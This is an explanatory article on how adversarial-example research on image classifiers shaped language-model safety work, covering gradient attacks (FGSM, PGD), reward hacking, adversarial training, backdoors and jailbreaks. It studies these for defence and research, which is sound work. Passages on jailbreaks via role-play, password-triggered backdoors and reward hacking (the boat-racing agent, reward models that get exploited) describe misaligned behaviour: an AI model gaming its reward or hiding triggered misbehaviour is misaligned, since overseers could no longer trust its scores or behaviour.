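# What computer vision research passed on to the safety of language models

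## What do readers need to know about image classifiers and language models?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "container ship". A language model is a program that continues text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Both are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. From about 2013 to 2020, researchers who studied how machine learning goes wrong ran many of their experiments on image classifiers. They found that changes to a picture too small to see could change a classifier's answer, that programs for reading medical scans relied on clues unrelated to disease, and that driving systems failed on roads unlike those in their training data. After 2020, researchers turned to language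 models and brought their older concepts and expectations with them, some of which fitted the new systems while others misdirected their research.

### How an image classifier learns

A digital image is already a list of numbers: the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier takes this list and computes a score z for every category. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

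p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all categories j

Every probability comes out positive and together they add up to one. The category with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

Before training, the weights are random, and so are the answers. Training requires images labelled with the right category, and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p(y), where y is the right category. A network that gives the right category a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that image. Blind guessing among a thousand categories gives a probability of 0.001 and a loss of about 6.9. The training program computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which is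 called gradient descent, and repeats this over many batches of images. Nobody describes a cat to the network, so it can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, whether or not a person would think it relevant.

Researchers use the same calculus to make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. They hold the weights fixed and use the gradient to find changes to the pixels that raise the loss.

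According to the textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, for two decades most computer vision researchers designed by hand the features that a program extracted from an image, and training adjusted only the last step, which sorted those features into categories. The shift to learning from raw pixels came with ImageNet, a large dataset, and a yearly competition on part of it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the competition. They collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines, paid online workers to check them, and gave each competition image one of 1000 labels. They chose the categories so that none contained another, and they withheld the labels of the test images. A program could make five guesses per image, and its error was the fraction of test images for which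 all five were wrong.

### How developers make a language model

Text also has to be turned into numbers. A tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made six open models, the five larger of which share a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

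The first and most expensive stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The loss is again cross-entropy, summed over positions in the text:

loss = −Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

When it predicts the next token, a language model is a kind of classifier that sorts the text so far into one of a quarter of a million classes, one for each possible token. Nobody has to label the training text by hand, because the right answer is the token that came next. To write, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

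Because their labels are free, language models can train on enormous datasets. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the mix, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages that people had linked to. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about fifty times as many. Other models now write much of the training text. The K2 Team, for example, produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining.

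A model that predicts web pages well may still be a poor assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question is sometimes another question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that made chatbots practical. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning, making it more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly. The imitation step used about 13,000 requests and the ranking step about 33,000, a tiny amount of data compared with the pretraining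 text. Even so, contractors preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

Developers have since added stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes pipelines that combine imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning in increasingly elaborate ways. In part of K2-Horizon's training, the model worked in a software sandbox or with a search engine, and a verifier scored the outcome of the task. Developers still use human preferences. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company trained the models on internet text, other datasets and synthetic data, then trained them towards values it has written down in a "constitution". The card also reports that Anthropic pays workers for preference selection.

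### Where the two kinds of system differ

Image classifiers and language models differ most clearly in their output. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a short script can count its mistakes. A language model produces open-ended text, and no script can check it for many of the properties that matter most. In *Position*, a paper about attacks on machine learning, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pointed out that "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers therefore often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count any answer short of a refusal as harmful, even when its content is useless. Two rates of harmful output may therefore differ only because researchers used different judges, whereas error rates on ImageNet are directly comparable.

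Image classifiers and language models also take different kinds of input. Pixel values are continuous, so a researcher can raise one by a hundredth and the picture still shows the same thing. Vision researchers could therefore set a simple limit on an attacker, such as moving each pixel by at most 8/255, and search for damaging changes by following the gradient. Text is made of discrete tokens, so no word lies one hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", and one small word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Rando and colleagues observed that gradient methods work less well on text because it is discrete, and that the best attacks on language models often came from human experts. But a vision-language model, which takes images along with text, also accepts continuous input.

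ImageNet's organisers knew what was in their dataset and kept training and test images apart. Both are hard to do with text collected from across the web. Brown and colleagues tried to remove their test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. They skipped several standard tests because the training data contained the underlying Wikipedia text. They estimated that the remaining overlap made little difference on most tests. Still, while a pencil sketch is plainly a new sort of input for a classifier trained on photographs, it is difficult to say what would be new to a model trained on much of the internet, often without any public record of what that included.

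The last difference is that an ImageNet classifier does one task, while a language model can do many. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets without changing its weights, by putting an instruction or a few worked examples in its input. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models and found that 45.6% were for a piece of writing and only 3.5% were for a classification.

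A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general, such as a watermark that appears on most pictures of horses. Brown and colleagues argued that the danger of a model exploiting such links grows with the power of the model and the narrowness of its training data. On that view, a language model's great power raises the danger, while its broad training lowers it. They also listed avoiding spurious correlations among the advantages of giving a model only an instruction, except for correlations that run through the whole body of training text. The breadth of language models' training was therefore a reason from the start to doubt that the failures of image classifiers would carry over to them unchanged.

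### Alignment, robustness and the worst case

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves intend. Ouyang and colleagues counted both explicit intentions, such as following an instruction, and implicit ones, such as telling the truth. They called next-token prediction "misaligned" because predicting web text and helping a user are different objectives. They said their method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim that it captured human values in general. Other researchers use the word in a stronger sense that covers the goals a system pursues as well as its visible behaviour.

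Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working as intended when its inputs change. An attacker may change them, or conditions may differ from those in training, as when a self-driving car trained in sunshine has to drive in snow. Researchers call the second kind of change distribution shift.

How robust a system looks depends heavily on which inputs one counts. Average-case performance is how it does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how it does on the most damaging input that the rules permit. In symbols, with L for the loss, x for an input, y for its right answer and S(x) for the permitted altered versions of x:

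average case: the mean of L(x, y) over typical inputs
worst case: the mean of the largest L(x′, y) over all x′ in S(x)

An image classifier can do far worse on small changes chosen to fool it than on heavy random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained small networks to read handwritten digits. When they added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%. They then searched for the most harmful changes and found some, about one sixteenth as large as the noise, that reduced accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such changes as "intentionally worst-case perturbations". Random testing would almost never find them.

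For this reason, we can infer little about the worst case from a good average. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats robustness to attack as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy, since an attacker can often reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to the level of random guessing. The same distinction applies to alignment. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in ordinary wording but complies when they are embedded in elaborate role-play is aligned on average but not in the worst case. An input like this, which gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, is called a jailbreak. The formula is harder to apply to language models because it needs a set S(x) of permitted changes, and nobody has agreed on one for text.

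### From ImageNet to chatbots

The modern period of computer vision began in 2012. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented a network with 60 million weights, soon known as AlexNet. Their entry won that year's ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which still used hand-designed features. A year later, the vast majority of entrants used deep networks. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained person, and to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

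People had tricked spam filters for years, and in December 2013, soon after deep networks first succeeded at classifying images, Szegedy and colleagues showed that these networks could be tricked too. They made barely noticeable changes to photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, and AlexNet then labelled one after another as an ostrich. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a fast way to produce such images, which made experiments easier to run.

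GPT-3 arrived in May 2020, and the paper by Ouyang and colleagues followed in March 2022. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that research on attacks had shifted to language models. They judged that even robustness to tiny changes in an image, which they called a "toy" problem, was still largely unsolved after a decade of work.

Many of the same people worked on both image classifiers and language models. Ilya Sutskever, for example, co-wrote the AlexNet paper, the 2013 paper on adversarial examples and the GPT-3 paper. This overlap makes it likely that ideas passed from one field to the other, but it doesn't show whether they were useful there.

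### What counts as transfer

An idea from vision research *transferred* if researchers on language models took it up and it then predicted or explained a result. Uptake alone is not enough, because a field can adopt a term that never helps predict or explain anything. Resemblance is not enough either. A classifier may change its answer when a few pixels change, and a chatbot may change its answer when the user rewords a question, but anyone could have noticed the chatbot's behavior without reading a paper on images.

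An idea *misled* researchers if they took it up and it led them to expect a result that never came, or to work hard on a problem that turned out to matter little for language models. An idea that nobody took up neither helped nor misled them.

Uptake is fairly easy to establish from citations and borrowed methods. The other half of the test takes more judgement. A prediction made in advance is better evidence than a later explanation, because people can fit an explanation to almost any result once they know it. Language-model researchers may also have reached the same idea without help. A single line of work can receive both verdicts if its warning was sound but its remedy was not.

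## How did failures of image classifiers enter the alignment agenda?

Alignment researchers took up the failures of image classifiers mainly through two research agendas, published in 2016 and 2021, and blog posts by Paul Christiano, who later led work on language models at OpenAI. The 2016 agenda used adversarial examples as a warning about rewards. Christiano saw adversarial training, or training a model on attacks found against it, as a possible way to prevent disasters. The 2021 agenda made robustness one of four branches of safety research. All of these sources also drew on other fields, so it is harder to say how much vision contributed.

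### A learned reward can be fooled

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) aimed to move the discussion of AI accidents from superintelligence to experiments that researchers could run at once. It described five problems using an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of removing it. It might do poor work because people could check it only rarely, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop. Or it might learn its methods in an office and then use them on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

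Vision research mattered most to the second problem, reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. A programmer can write down the reward for winning a board game, but can't write a formula for whether an office is clean. Developers would have to train a neural network to judge that, and Amodei and colleagues pointed out that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

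Suppose that a behaviour b has true value R(b), and that the network's score for it is

score(b) = R(b) + e(b)

where e(b) is the network's error. On typical behaviours the error may be tiny. But training pushes the system towards whatever scores highest, and a behaviour can score highly either because it is good or because the network badly overrates it. The more behaviours the system can try, the more likely it is to find one of the second kind. Training can therefore seek out the reward network's errors much as an attacker seeks out images that fool a classifier, though nobody intends any harm. In this way a finding about hostile inputs became a worry about ordinary training.

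The argument anticipated how language models would be trained. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained one using a reward model that was a network of exactly this kind. But Amodei and colleagues gave the argument a modest place, as one of six routes to reward hacking. They called adversarial examples "just one manifestation" of the problem, so defences against them could solve only part of it.

Vision contributed less to Amodei and colleagues' discussion of distribution shift. Some of them had seen the problem themselves in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their mistakes. They mentioned a wrong medical diagnosis and a robot's visual check of its route only as passing examples. They wrote p₀ for the distribution of inputs in training and p\* for the distribution in use, and wanted a system to do well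 on p\* often and to detect when it was doing badly.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers weighting each training example x by p\*(x)/p₀(x), its probability in use divided by its probability in training. If night scenes make up 1% of the training data and 50% of the inputs in use, each night scene counts fifty times. The estimate of the system's performance then depends on a few examples and becomes unreliable. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. Nobody can test that assumption without labelled data from the new setting, so the system may fail without warning.

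### Failures that must not happen once

A few weeks before that agenda appeared, Christiano published *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), which considered events so bad that they must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. A system that causes one disaster in a million trips can still have excellent average performance.

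In Christiano's model, an agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, a judge can label any transcript, real or invented, as catastrophic or not. A transcript is catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it could reasonably be expected to handle. With unlimited computing power, the solution would be simple. Before each real episode, the developers would search every possible environment for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat the search until they found no more. But the number of environments grows exponentially, which makes this search impractical.

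Christiano therefore proposed a second learning system, an adversary, to approximate the search. The adversary acts as the agent's environment and earns +1 if the agent causes a catastrophe and −1 if the agent avoids one. The agent may act in the real world only after avoiding catastrophe in a set number of consecutive games. This is adversarial training without the small fixed limit on changes that had made it manageable for images. The adversary could invent any plausible situation, and a judge had to decide whether the outcome was a catastrophe because there was no label to compare it with.

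In February 2018 he returned to the subject and named three approaches: adversarial training, verification and transparency. Verification means proving that no permitted input makes a system fail, and transparency means looking inside a network to see what it is computing. Most of the papers he gave as examples were about image networks. He thought the difficulty of guaranteeing worst-case performance was among the most likely reasons alignment might be impossible for systems built with current methods.

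He also explained why adversarial training might not be enough. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. An adversary given a thousand times as long will find only about ten more failures, and others will appear in the world, which is far more complex than any training procedure. Verification is limited because it needs a precise statement for a program to try to prove, such as "the label must not change when pixels move by at most 8/255", and "do nothing catastrophic" is not precise enough.

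Christiano was mostly interested in malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. A classifier that calls a school bus an ostrich is only mistaken. He could therefore learn from image classifiers that failures are rare and hard to search for, but not whether a system would ever work against its developers.

He had another reason to learn from attackers. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* summarizes his view that an adversary would probably engineer any hard failure before it arose naturally. If so, computer security is a good place to look for early signs of alignment problems. An obvious exception is a system that misbehaves only when it sees a particular password, because an outsider has almost no chance of finding the password but the system can recognize it without searching.

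Researchers then tried the idea on a language model. Christiano proposed that Redwood Research, a non-profit on whose board he sat, train a model to continue stories without anyone in them getting injured. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, one of the researchers, traced the project to Christiano's division of alignment into two difficulties, judging whether an output is good and avoiding rare catastrophes. The project clearly shows that alignment researchers took up the idea, but its results were disappointing. In a note later added to its report, Redwood called the tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results"; BlueDot Impact's *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training* reproduces the note.

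### Robustness becomes a branch of safety research

By 2018, some accounts of AI safety treated robustness as an established part of the field. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes how Ortega and Maini divided AI safety in 2018 into specification (giving a system the right goal), robustness (keeping it safe when conditions change) and assurance (understanding and controlling it).

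In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues presented their agenda as a revision of the 2016 one "with the benefit of five years of hindsight". They divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers the institutions and computer networks around an AI system. They put robustness first, and much of what they wrote about it came from computer vision.

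Hendrycks and colleagues used stop signs to explain why rare events are hard. A sign may be tilted, partly hidden or made of lights. A driver should ignore one that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but there are many of them, and one mistake can be fatal. The researchers wrote that models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data still could not handle unusual road scenes. They concluded that more data would not be enough, and that future systems would face harder cases because those systems would work in environments more complicated than a road.

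The evidence from roads shows that a large dataset about one task can leave dangerous gaps, but it is weaker evidence about a model whose training covers thousands of tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues also repeated the 2016 argument about rewards. If one network defines what is valuable and another is trained to maximise it, the training rewards the second network for exploiting the first one's errors. They therefore recommended that developers make reward networks robust to attack and test them regularly for loopholes. They also took a warning from face recognition about backdoors, which are behaviours planted during training that appear only when a trigger is present. For example, a building's camera might admit anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery.

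"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) also criticized vision research. Most work on adversarial robustness had used a norm ball, the set of inputs within a small fixed distance of an original, and the paper warned against relying too heavily on any one such simplification. A malware writer only needs to evade the detector, so the malware need not closely resemble a harmless program. Someone uploading a copyrighted picture can rotate it to avoid detection. The paper encouraged research on attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender has not anticipated. Researchers who read it before moving to language models had therefore been told not to treat tiny input changes as the whole problem.

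Some of the agenda's newer concerns came from language models. GPT-3 had learned arithmetic as it was scaled up, although nobody had set out to teach it, and Hendrycks and colleagues worried that dangerous abilities might appear in the same way. Image classifiers had given little cause for this worry, because a network trained to read handwritten digits can do little else.

### People and money

Some of the people who wrote the agendas went on to build language models. Dario Amodei, who worked at Google Brain in 2016, co-wrote the GPT-3 paper in 2020. John Schulman of OpenAI co-wrote both agendas, and he and Christiano co-wrote the paper by Ouyang and colleagues. Christiano, however, came from learning theory rather than vision. According to an interview with AXRP (2021), he finished his doctorate in that field in 2017 and ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before he moved to the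 Alignment Research Center.

Other researchers did start with images. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a method for testing the robustness of image classifiers. Carlini was at Google when he co-wrote the 2021 agenda, and he later co-wrote the paper by Rando and colleagues on attacks against language models. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a benchmark of blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images in 2019. Hendrycks published a test of language models' knowledge in 2021, the same year as the agenda. Zico Kolter co-wrote a 2019 paper on classifiers whose robustness can be proved.

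In *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, a talk to safety researchers, Dawn Song described the shift from vision systems to language models as it was happening. Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, had helped make physical objects that fool vision systems, and the Science Museum in London now holds some of these objects. She said that language models trained to be safe were brittle under attack, and mentioned that Zico Kolter would present a universal attack on them the next day. She also described work led by Dan Hendrycks on reading and steering a language model's internal activity. Attacks had made tremendous progress, she said, but there were no effective general defences.

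Companies funded some of this work, since Google and OpenAI employed four of the six people who wrote the 2016 agenda. There was also public and charitable funding. In 2021 Hendrycks held graduate fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022, published talks by Song and Carlini. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), it argued that every current system is vulnerable to attack and that this creates serious problems for existing alignment proposals.

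### What the publication counts show

Paper counts give a rough idea of how the field changed. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and found 2,182 mainly about the safety of highly capable AI. The number of these papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Over the same years, interpretability, the study of how models work inside, fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%.

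The 2020 figures are shaky. Silva marked the shares for any year with fewer than 50 papers as unstable, and 2020 had only 34, so a single paper is worth about three percentage points. Interpretability's share of the field fell from 55.9% in 2020, but the number of papers grew more than twentyfold, from 19 to roughly 417 in 2025.

The figures also cannot show whether vision research contributed to the rise, because the sorting rules exclude most of that research. Silva counted attacks on narrow vision models as "reliability" and attacks on language models as "safety". Silva was more generous with interpretability, counting a paper as safety if it offered general insight into how models represent things, even if it studied a toy model. A 2020 paper could therefore count as safety if it looked inside an image network, but not if it attacked the same network. These rules may explain some of the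 apparent shift from understanding models to attacking them.

The 60% covers more than attack and defence. Of the 1,206 papers Silva placed in its groups over the six years, 398 were about alignment training, 422 were about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and only 127 were mainly about adversarial robustness. A broader definition of safety would change these figures. An earlier study by Roytburg and Miller counted robustness as safety, and Silva found that 31.0% of the papers they had called safety fell under reliability in the new scheme, while 27.3% fell under safety.

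### Is vision robustness a small version of alignment?

Stanislav Fort, who works on attacks against image classifiers, argued in 2024 that image classification and alignment pose a similar problem. People can recognise a tortoise but cannot write down how they do it, so developers train classifiers on examples. Human values are also easier to apply than to write down, and developers teach them in a similarly crude way. The classifiers agree closely with human judgement on typical images but fail catastrophically on images that an attacker has chosen. Fort expected the same of more general systems. He thought researchers should solve the vision problem first because it is smaller, has good benchmarks, and has to be solved for alignment anyway.

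His central point is that failures can be both extremely rare and extremely numerous. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If an attacker can raise or lower each number by a fixed amount, there are 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible altered images, or about 10⁴⁵³¹³. Suppose only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them fools the classifier. Random testing would almost certainly never find one, but a directed search would have more than 10⁴⁴⁰⁰⁰ to find. The number of possible prompts is also astronomically large, so a chatbot that passes every routine test may still have many jailbreaks.

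The claim that alignment requires a solution to the vision problem is harder to defend. People agree on whether a photograph shows a tortoise, but they often disagree about what is harmful or right, so even a perfect method for copying human judgement would leave open whose judgement to copy. The norm-ball problem also leaves out protections available to chatbot developers. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that defending a system may be practical if attackers cannot see inside it and can send it only a limited number of queries. Some alignment failures also need no attacker. The Redwood project studied a model that made unintended mistakes, not one that behaved well until it had a chance to do harm, and Christiano acknowledged this gap. He guessed that such differences made the work about half as useful, not a hundred times less useful.

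Alex Ray, who also co-wrote the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, was much more critical. He recalled whole rooms of conference posters about small variations on norm-ball attacks. Nearly all included a claim that the work would help AI safety, and he thought nearly all of these claims were wrong. He argued that adversarial training mainly improves a product by removing errors its developers can see, and leaves the ones they can't. It takes a lot of computing power, and training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against another. He also suggested, as a "wild conjecture", that it might create new weaknesses while removing old ones.

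Ray gave no count of the posters or their promises, so his charge of hype relies on memory. Song's remark about defences and Redwood's correction of its own report are both consistent with it, though. A safety method is no worse for also improving the product, and companies may be more willing to adopt it for that reason. Ray's point about invisible errors is stronger. It is close to Christiano's own worry about failures that take exponentially longer to find, and it applies to any method that repairs a system one discovered failure at a time. Ray did allow that a strong enough adversary with a wide enough range of attacks might eventually produce a robust model.

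Fort and Ray disagree less than they seem to. Fort also called adversarial training a brute-force method that cannot scale, because it patches failures one by one. He defended vision as a place to look for a better method, while Ray disputed the claim that the existing one led to alignment. Fort's proposal would prove useful if someone found a defence for image classifiers that also worked on language models. Results so far are discouraging, as Carlini told alignment researchers in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

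### Ideas that came from elsewhere

People were attacking text classifiers well before anyone fooled a deep image network. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes spam detectors as among the first uses of machine learning in security, and so among the first targets. In 2008, five years before Szegedy and colleagues published their altered photographs, an attack used training data to undermine SpamBayes, a filter that gives each word in a message a spam score and combines the scores. The attackers sent it emails full of dictionary words. Once the filter had trained on these as spam, it gave every word in the dictionary a higher spam score and became liable to block legitimate mail.

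*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, calls it a misconception that research on adversarial attacks began in 2014. It argues that deep-learning researchers independently rediscovered phenomena that security researchers had already studied at length.

Researchers studying language understanding also found shortcuts in their own data. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups showed that models could do well on reading and reasoning tests without the skill the tests were meant to measure. In a well-known case from 2018, a program had to say whether one sentence contradicted another. It could often answer correctly without seeing the first sentence, because the people who wrote the contradictions had so often used words such as "nobody" and "never". Because these studies were about text, they were a closer precedent than medical imaging for later work on shortcuts in language models.

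The idea of reward hacking is older still, and its danger could be seen without image classifiers. Economists knew it as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Amodei and colleagues took examples from evolutionary computing, including a circuit that was supposed to keep time but evolved into a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Hendrycks and colleagues cited a reinforcement learning program that scored highly in a boat-racing game without finishing the race, by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

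Language model researchers would probably have reached most of the same warnings without computer vision research. People try to misuse chatbots, just as they tried to evade spam filters, so jailbreaks would have appeared even if nobody had read about adversarial images. *Wild Patterns* describes how vision researchers rediscovered the security problem without help, which suggests that language researchers could have done so too.

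Images made some failures easier to see and measure. People can read the words a spammer changes, but an altered photograph can look identical to the original and still be misclassified. This shows that a network can match people on ordinary inputs without judging them as people do. Images also let researchers compare defences under a fixed limit on how much an attacker could change the input. Without experiments on images, the 2016 argument that a learned reward will contain errors a system can exploit would have rested mostly on analogies with economics and video games.

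## How do adversarial examples work, and why did most defences fail?

An attacker makes an adversarial example by keeping a classifier's weights fixed and changing the image using the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels. Any network that gradient descent can train has such a gradient. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," Carlini told alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

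### Following the gradient to the pixels

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Vision researchers therefore confined the attacker to a norm ball, whose radius ε sets how far the altered image may be from the original. They usually measured distance in one of two ways. The max norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. A limit of 8/255 lets every number change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a Euclidean distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps or 1000 pixels by 8.

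The fast attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL lists the slope of the loss for each number in the image, and the sign function keeps only whether that slope is positive or negative. Every number therefore moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On handwritten digits with an ε of 0.25, this one step caused a network to misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People could still read the digits easily. A step about as small as an image file can record changed the label that one ImageNet classifier gave a photograph.

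The method is quick but crude. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, notes that its designers wanted efficiency more than a high success rate. The slopes at the original image may be wrong a short distance away, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(x(t), y)) ]

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Proj moves any number that has left the norm ball back to the ball's edge. Researchers call this attack projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) started PGD from random points inside the ball and made it central to its work on defence. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "ostrich", an attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising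 the loss for the right one.

### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier shows why these attacks succeed. Let its score for a category be a weighted sum of the numbers in the image:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so that n is 150,528, and suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and that the attacker may move each number by 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers the ones with negative weights. Each change then adds only about 0.0003 to the score, but all of them push the same way:

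worst-case change: 150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel. The sum of n independent terms of equal size and random sign is typically about √n times one term:

typical random change: √150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12

The worst case is larger by a factor of √n, which is about 388 here. After the softmax function, a rise of 47 in one category's score multiplies its odds against any category with an unchanged score by more than 10²⁰, while a rise of 0.12 multiplies them by about 1.13.

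Average-case testing therefore misses the problem almost completely. In this example, a random change has less than a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of raising the score by even 1, while a single gradient step raises it by 47. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* makes the same point about rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

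Cancellation also explains why noisy training images gave little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise as large as the attacker's changes, and their one-step attack still fooled them 86.2% or 90.4% of the time, depending on the kind of noise. Averaging the answers of several networks hardly helped either. An attack aimed at a group of twelve fooled it 91.1% of the time.

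### Why classifiers have this weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that real networks fail because they behave much like the weighted sum above, whereas other researchers had blamed the extreme irregularity of deep networks. Designers build networks from parts that are linear over most of their range because such networks are easier to train. The linear explanation predicted that a one-step attack would work, and it did. It also helped to explain transfer, in which an image altered to fool one network also fools a separately trained one. If both networks have learned roughly the same linear rule, changing the image in the same direction harms both. When a deep network and a plain linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

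The networks are not strictly linear over the distance of an attack. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find exactly where a straight line through the input space passes from one piece to the next. The original image and its altered version lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. This contradicts the strict form of the linear explanation. But the addition argument only requires the gradient to remain a rough guide over the distance ε, and the success of one-step attacks shows that it often does.

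Other researchers traced the problem to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each number makes a classifier err on 1% of noisy copies of an image, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. The noise moves an image of 150,528 numbers a Euclidean distance of about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. But the boundary is about 0.23 from the original image, because only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters. The nearest error is therefore about 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. So a classifier that does well on noisy images can still have errors very close to almost every image.

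Geometry alone doesn't explain why separately trained networks share the same weaknesses, or why people looking at the same pictures mostly do not have them. (People who see an image only briefly do seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.) Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that datasets contain patterns that really do predict the right label but that people cannot see. They defined a feature f as any number computed from an image, scaled to average zero. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

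f is useful if the mean of y · f(x) is above zero
f is robustly useful if the mean of the lowest y · f(x + δ), over all permitted changes δ, is still above zero
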